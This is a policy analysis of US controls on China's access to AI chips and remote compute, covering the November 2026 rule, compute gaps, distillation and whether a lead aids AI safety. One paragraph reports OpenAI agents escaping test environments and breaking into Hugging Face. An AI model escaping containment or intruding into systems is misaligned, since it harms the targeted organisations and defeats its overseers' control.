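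The new rule appeared days later, on 16 November, as Trump left for a trip that included a meeting with Xi Jinping. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) portrays Commerce as rushing to look tough. But The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* describes a measure that people had expected for some time, so the scandal probably explains the rule's timing better than its content. Although BIS will have to enforce the rule, its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written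 by BIS".

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, which means it binds companies while the government takes comments until 19 January 2027. It has two main licence requirements. The first applies to anyone who ships or transfers advanced AI chips knowing that a data centre will use them to supply "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The second applies to advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer there is American-owned and the exporter reports the shipment.

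| Arrangement | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-owned company in Malaysia buys AI chips | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Malaysian company buys AI chips for its own work | Generally no licence | Licence needed for the destination |
| Malaysian company buys AI chips and rents significant compute to a Chinese company | Generally no licence | Licence needed for both destination and use |
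| American-owned data centre in Malaysia does the same | Generally no licence | Licence needed for the use only |

The law still regulates the movement of chips, so the rule reaches data centres that already have them by treating a switch to serving Chinese customers as a transfer that needs a licence. Operators that were supplying significant compute to such customers before the rule was published have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements contestable. Lawler's bill would give the government a stronger legal basis because it would cover access to compute directly.

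"Significant" has a number attached. BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The threshold is 12 million TPP at one data centre or across several that work as a linked whole. A chip with a peak of 5 × 10^15 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic scores 5,000 × 8 = 40,000, so the threshold works out as:

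12,000,000 ÷ 40,000 = 300 chips

That is 3 percent of the 10,000-chip cluster in the earlier example. At the same efficiency, 300 such chips would need about nine years to do what the full cluster does in 100 days. A Chinese start-up can therefore rent enough chips to run experiments, but not enough to train a frontier model in a useful amount of time.

Two features soften the rule. Officials will review applications case by case, without a presumption of refusal, and the use requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies. This exemption could be hard to police, since a data centre operator would need to know what its customer is running as well as who the customer is.

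Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said on 29 November that the government would tighten controls if chips had reached China, and that sales of the next generation of advanced chips would face more rigorous procedures (Deccan Chronicle's *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says* (2026)). Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* says Washington can either bargain with Beijing over technology or enforce its controls robustly, and expects something in between. The past year began with permission to sell H200s and ended with limits on renting compute, which rather supports that forecast.

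### Should rented chips count?

If total computing power is what counts, as in the argument about scale attributed to Stewart, the chips' location shouldn't matter much. A government that restricted lithography machines but ignored rented chips would account for only part of the total. On this reasoning, Stewart should favour counting the chips that Chinese companies own or rent abroad, which the use requirement in the November rule comes close to doing.

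Her other main concern, leverage, complicates matters. A cloud provider can close a Chinese customer's account at any time, whereas a lithography machine sold to China can keep making chips for years. Washington can therefore put pressure on Chinese companies that depend on rented American chips, much as Stewart fears Beijing will be able to put pressure on American manufacturers. Cutting those companies off completely would end that leverage and give them another reason to buy from Huawei.

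But closing a customer's account stops only future work. Once a training run has finished, the customer can copy the weights home and keep them. So her reasoning supports a limit on large training runs, with small-scale access left open, more than a ban on all renting. A threshold with case-by-case licences fits that fairly well, if BIS has the staff to tell one kind of application from the other.

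### Should partners face caps?

On equipment, Stewart wants to seek agreement first and use compulsion only if that fails. By that standard, Washington should have offered governments terms before announcing the diffusion rule's caps. Instead, it announced the caps first, then offered to relax them for governments that accepted its terms.

However, her approach is harder to apply to data centres than to lithography. She told NBC News that the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and "a pocketful of other countries" know how to make the most advanced chips (Silverado Policy Accelerator). That few governments can negotiate an agreement, but well over a hundred countries could host a data centre, and a deal with Malaysia achieves little if the chips go to its neighbour instead. After the May 2025 announcement, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that controls on one group of countries would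 push smuggling to the next, perhaps in India or Latin America, until officials tired of "whack-a-mole" and returned to something like the diffusion rule's tiers. The November list already includes Brazil, and the Commerce Secretary can add to it. The risk that smuggling will keep moving is the best argument for a worldwide system that Stewart's own premises allow, because she accepts compulsion where agreement cannot work.

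The United States mostly needs these partners to help with enforcement. Singapore's police went with American agents to inspect Megaspeed's sites, and no American rule can replace that kind of help. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that Singapore's government responded to the November rule by defending the country as a "trusted international business hub" and saying that it was engaging with American authorities to review the details. This suggests that the two governments had not settled the details beforehand.

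The exemption for American-owned buyers makes the problem worse. A Malaysian cloud company now has to wait for a licence, while an American competitor in Malaysia only needs its supplier to file a report. Stewart objects to controls that shift sales from American companies to allied rivals. This exemption shifts business to American companies instead, and partner governments could reasonably suspect that security is not the only motive.

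Her reasoning therefore supports the use requirement more than the destination requirement. The use requirement limits compute for Chinese companies and leaves a partner's own industry mostly alone, so it satisfies her concern with capacity with modest diplomatic strain. The destination requirement burdens the partner directly. It would fit her order of steps better if Washington offered each of the five countries a way off the list, for instance by dropping the licence requirement once the country adopted and enforced its own checks on data centre customers. Under the rule, governments that tolerate evasion instead face the threat of import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system.

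## Does denying China compute slow dangerous AI capabilities?

Defending these controls as AI safety policy means claiming that they leave China with less compute, that the shortage holds back Chinese frontier models, and that weaker Chinese models make the world safer. Stewart doesn't need the last claim, because her concern is national power, and weaker Chinese models add to America's relative power whatever American companies are building. She has made no known public statement on catastrophic AI risk, such as a model escaping human control or helping someone make a biological weapon.

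### How much less compute China has

Huawei runs one of China's largest AI data centres at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its capacity in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, a study for the research group Epoch AI. They counted the cooling units in satellite images to work out how much heat the units could remove, and therefore how much power the servers could draw. They used estimates of Huawei's sales to judge which chips were inside. They estimated that the data centre holds about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that analysts use as a common unit.

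Horinger has about 7 percent of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Estimates for Horinger range widely, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, but even the top of that range would be only about 12 percent of Colossus 2.

China trails the United States by less in total compute than in the size of its biggest sites. In the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, the technology analyst Dan Wang puts American compute at roughly seven times China's. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) puts it at nine times. The difference is much larger for newly made chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye 2026) projects that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute, the former National Security Council official David Feith cited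 an estimate that Huawei would produce 1 to 2 percent as much as the whole United States in 2026.

Chinese companies have more compute than Huawei's output alone would give them because they also use Nvidia chips, some bought legally, some rented abroad and some smuggled. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. The working servers at Horinger, one of China's largest AI sites, account for about 170 megawatts (Epoch AI, *Huawei Horinger*, 2026). That makes the restricted chips' total power nearly nine times that of Horinger's servers, and the difference in compute is larger still because Nvidia's chips do more with each watt.

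So the controls cut China's supply, but by less than the written rules imply. Beijing is also responsible for part of the shortage. Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by April 2026, months after Washington agreed to license them, and Rhodium Group says the Chinese government is trying to do without American chips to become self-reliant.

### Why Chinese models trail by only months

Although China has a seventh of the compute, Wang puts the American labs only six to nine months ahead. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper figure. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) had predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but that the United States would keep its advantage in total compute.

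One reason the lead is so short is that AI gets cheaper very quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Suppose that the compute needed for training fell at the same rate. A country with one seventh of the leader's compute could then reproduce today's best model once the requirement had fallen sevenfold:

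catch-up time = log(compute gap) ÷ log(yearly efficiency gain) = log 7 ÷ log 13 ≈ 0.76 years

That is about nine months, close to the lead that Wang describes, though the match is partly luck. Epoch's estimate is about the cost of running models, and training requirements may well fall more slowly, which would lengthen the delay. Growth in China's own compute would shorten it. Under this formula, further denial adds little delay when efficiency improves this fast. Doubling the compute gap from 6 to 12 adds only about three months.

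National totals also exaggerate the difference between individual companies, because both countries divide their chips among many firms. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts Google's share of the world's advanced compute at about 15 percent, OpenAI's at 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek's at barely 1 percent. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, a much smaller ratio than the national one. If the Chinese government pooled the country's chips in a single project, China could narrow the gap at the frontier without acquiring more.

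Chinese developers also learn directly from American models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures and other documents on the practice for an investigation carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model. A developer can reuse an expensive answer as often as it likes after paying for it once.

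A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Both sides have some reason to favor their own explanation, so the dispute is hard to settle from outside. Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and it doesn't remove the need for advanced chips. But it lets Chinese companies benefit from American compute they never bought or rented, and chip controls can't prevent that.

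DeepSeek provides the most direct evidence that a shortage of good chips slows a Chinese developer. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis reported that using Huawei chips had delayed training of DeepSeek's next model, and that Western hardware still produced most of DeepSeek's output. By December 2026 DeepSeek was saying that Huawei's Ascend 950 handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

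Serving users is easier than training, however. A faulty chip interrupts only a few conversations when serving users, but in a large training run it can hold up thousands of other chips. Epoch AI has described the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects developers to keep training on Western chips when they can get them. They can still train on domestic chips at extra cost. The delivery company Meituan says it has trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible.

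### What a compute lead still buys

Compute still matters even if a follower can match last year's model cheaply, because labs use most of their chips for work other than final training runs, including testing ideas, many of which fail. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2023 that "we always wanted to carry out larger-scale experiments" and had therefore gathered as much computing power as possible (CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* has the interview). Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast. This is roughly a square-root relationship, so a lab needs four times the chips to go twice as fast. That return is poor, but the gains add up over several years.

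Compute also limits how many copies of a model can work at once. Parrack argues that even if American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers, including systems that defend computer networks. This is probably the strongest link between Stewart's concern with national power and the amount of compute each country has. The link is weaker for Chinese models that anyone can download, because data centres outside China can run them. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services help those models spread.

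A company can distil only capabilities that another model already has, so somebody must first pay for the experiments and large training run that produce a new one. Rhodium Group identifies a bigger dispute behind this one, over recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors. If that process gives the leader a decisive and growing advantage, a lead of a few months could matter enormously. If its effects arrive gradually, followers should be able to keep catching up as they do now.

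### Do controls speed up China's own chipmaking?

Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others who favour looser rules argue that tighter controls push China to become self-reliant sooner and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American chips. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued in December 2025 that controls hasten China's switch to domestic alternatives. This argument has some merit, because every customer Huawei gains helps pay for its next chip and finds bugs in its software.

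The reply is mostly about quantity. In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire estimated Huawei's output at 5 percent of Nvidia's total AI computing power in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Huawei can make more every year and still fall further behind, because Nvidia's output grows faster. Epoch AI expects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and get nine times as much compute out of each gigabyte. Multiplied together, those advantages would leave Huawei with about 1 percent of Nvidia's computing power.

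American exports would greatly increase China's supply of computing power. McGuire calculated that three million H200s sold in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours controls, adds that a training cluster built from H200-generation chips could match a Blackwell cluster at about 50 percent higher cost. It expects such sales to do little to slow China's drive to make its own chips.

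Some of the apparent domestic substitution also relied on foreign manufacturing. Gregory Allen reported for CSIS in 2025 that, according to government officials, TSMC had made more than two million dies (the bare pieces of silicon inside a chip) that ended up with Huawei despite the controls. Epoch estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910Cs, which contain two dies each, and 600,000 910Bs, which contain one, by March 2026. Those chips contain about 2.4 million dies in total, so TSMC could have made most of them.

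The months without H200 sales also suggest that offering China access to chips is not enough to keep it dependent on them. Critics of the 2022 controls may be right that the controls hardened Beijing's resolve, but it would be difficult to reverse that effect now by selling chips to a government that wants to replace them.

Over a longer period the outcome depends heavily on Chinese factories. Rhodium Group estimated how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese firms under two policies:

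| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargain with Beijing and sell access to compute | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforce controls on chips, smuggling and remote access | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Enforcing the chip rules matters much more if Chinese factories struggle to make chips. This is the best argument for the equipment controls that Stewart supports, since they could keep Chinese production growing slowly. By the rough formula above, though, the difference between a 17-fold and a fivefold gap amounts to only about five or six months.

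### Does an American lead make AI safer?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made the best-known argument that denying China compute slows dangerous AI capabilities. In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he accepted that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down alone, and suggested using export controls to build a lead. With a two-year lead, he said, the United States could perhaps spend six months of it making its own models safe. He added that this "may be futile".

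Amodei has since made more specific proposals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for slower progress in capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. He wants much the same restrictions on equipment as Stewart, for a different reason, though Anthropic also has a commercial stake in the controls.

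The current lead of six to nine months leaves less margin than in his example, since a six-month pause would use up most or all of it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a shorter wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. The lead could absorb one such wait, but three in a row could exhaust it unless China slowed down too. The American Enterprise Institute's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) therefore treats reciprocal Chinese restraint as a condition of any American slowdown.

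Parrack is less worried, because he thinks the lead that matters is in compute. An American lab that gave up a few months of its lead could still match China's pace of research with a fraction of its chips and use the rest for safety and security. But he warns that the lead helps little if China can steal model weights or distil American models, and that the labs are not on course to protect themselves against a determined government.

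In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, rejects the belief that whoever first builds something like artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level abilities, wins a lasting strategic advantage. That belief gives governments strong reasons to hurry and to distrust agreements. In the newsletter essay *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) challenges Amodei by asking how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage he wants. Bauschard concedes that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

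Some evidence supports their side. Amodei's September essay called for restraint but also for cutting off China's chips, and Beijing, roughly as one would expect, dismissed it as a Cold War script. Americans may also be wrong to imagine that Chinese leaders are racing to build AGI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want to use AI as a practical tool (Chan (2026)). Chinese companies can have bigger ambitions than their government, but if Chan is right, broad denial harms a lot of ordinary economic activity to slow a project that Beijing hasn't prioritized.

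Still, denying China compute has not ended contact between the two governments. Their officials discussed distillation in Chengdu in July 2026, but the Chinese side made no concrete commitments. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss a slowdown at talks planned for September. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* counts a longer American lead as leverage in such negotiations. That could work if Washington were willing to trade some of that lead for limits on both sides. Triolo's objection would be hard to answer if Washington offered Beijing only permanent inferiority.

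A more basic problem with treating a lead as a form of safety is that export controls don't limit American training runs, which can also produce dangerous models. In the summer of 2026, agents made by OpenAI, an American company, escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Parrack writes that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents.

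The controls can lengthen the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance in an American lab and its spread to Chinese ones. A delay of six or nine months is useful for repairing software before more people can attack it, but it helps much less with a model that its own developer cannot control.

### Limits that cover every developer

Compute governance began as a broader idea than keeping chips from China. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues explained why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large clusters are hard to hide, owners can keep people from using them, officials can count the chips, and only a few companies make the best ones. A government could use these features to see who is training large models, direct compute towards beneficial work, or enforce limits on dangerous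 training. This reasoning applies to developers of any nationality, but export controls use the same features to exclude foreign buyers.

A limit on American labs could be fairly simple. Parrack's example is a cap on the compute they use for research and development, with no cap on running finished models for customers. The US government could impose this cap on its own, and the cap would slow frontier AI development, which denying chips to China cannot do.

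Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, want to go much further. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares several possible futures, including today's light-touch approach and one in which countries sabotage each other's projects. It finds the risk of catastrophe unacceptable in all of them except an internationally agreed halt, for which governments would first build the means to switch dangerous projects off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) drafts a deal that would halt dangerous capability advances in the United States as well as China, while preserving access to current, safe applications.

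These proposals also have a problem if the compute needed for a dangerous capability keeps shrinking. A fixed cap would become less restrictive every year, so officials would have to keep lowering it or also test what models can do.

An agreement would also need a reliable count of the chips on both sides, so the substitution debate matters here as well. Washington and its allies can trace chips that Nvidia designs and TSMC makes, at least until smugglers get hold of them, but they would need Beijing's cooperation to count chips made in Chinese factories. Even if China made too few chips to threaten the American lead, those chips could still make a treaty hard to verify.
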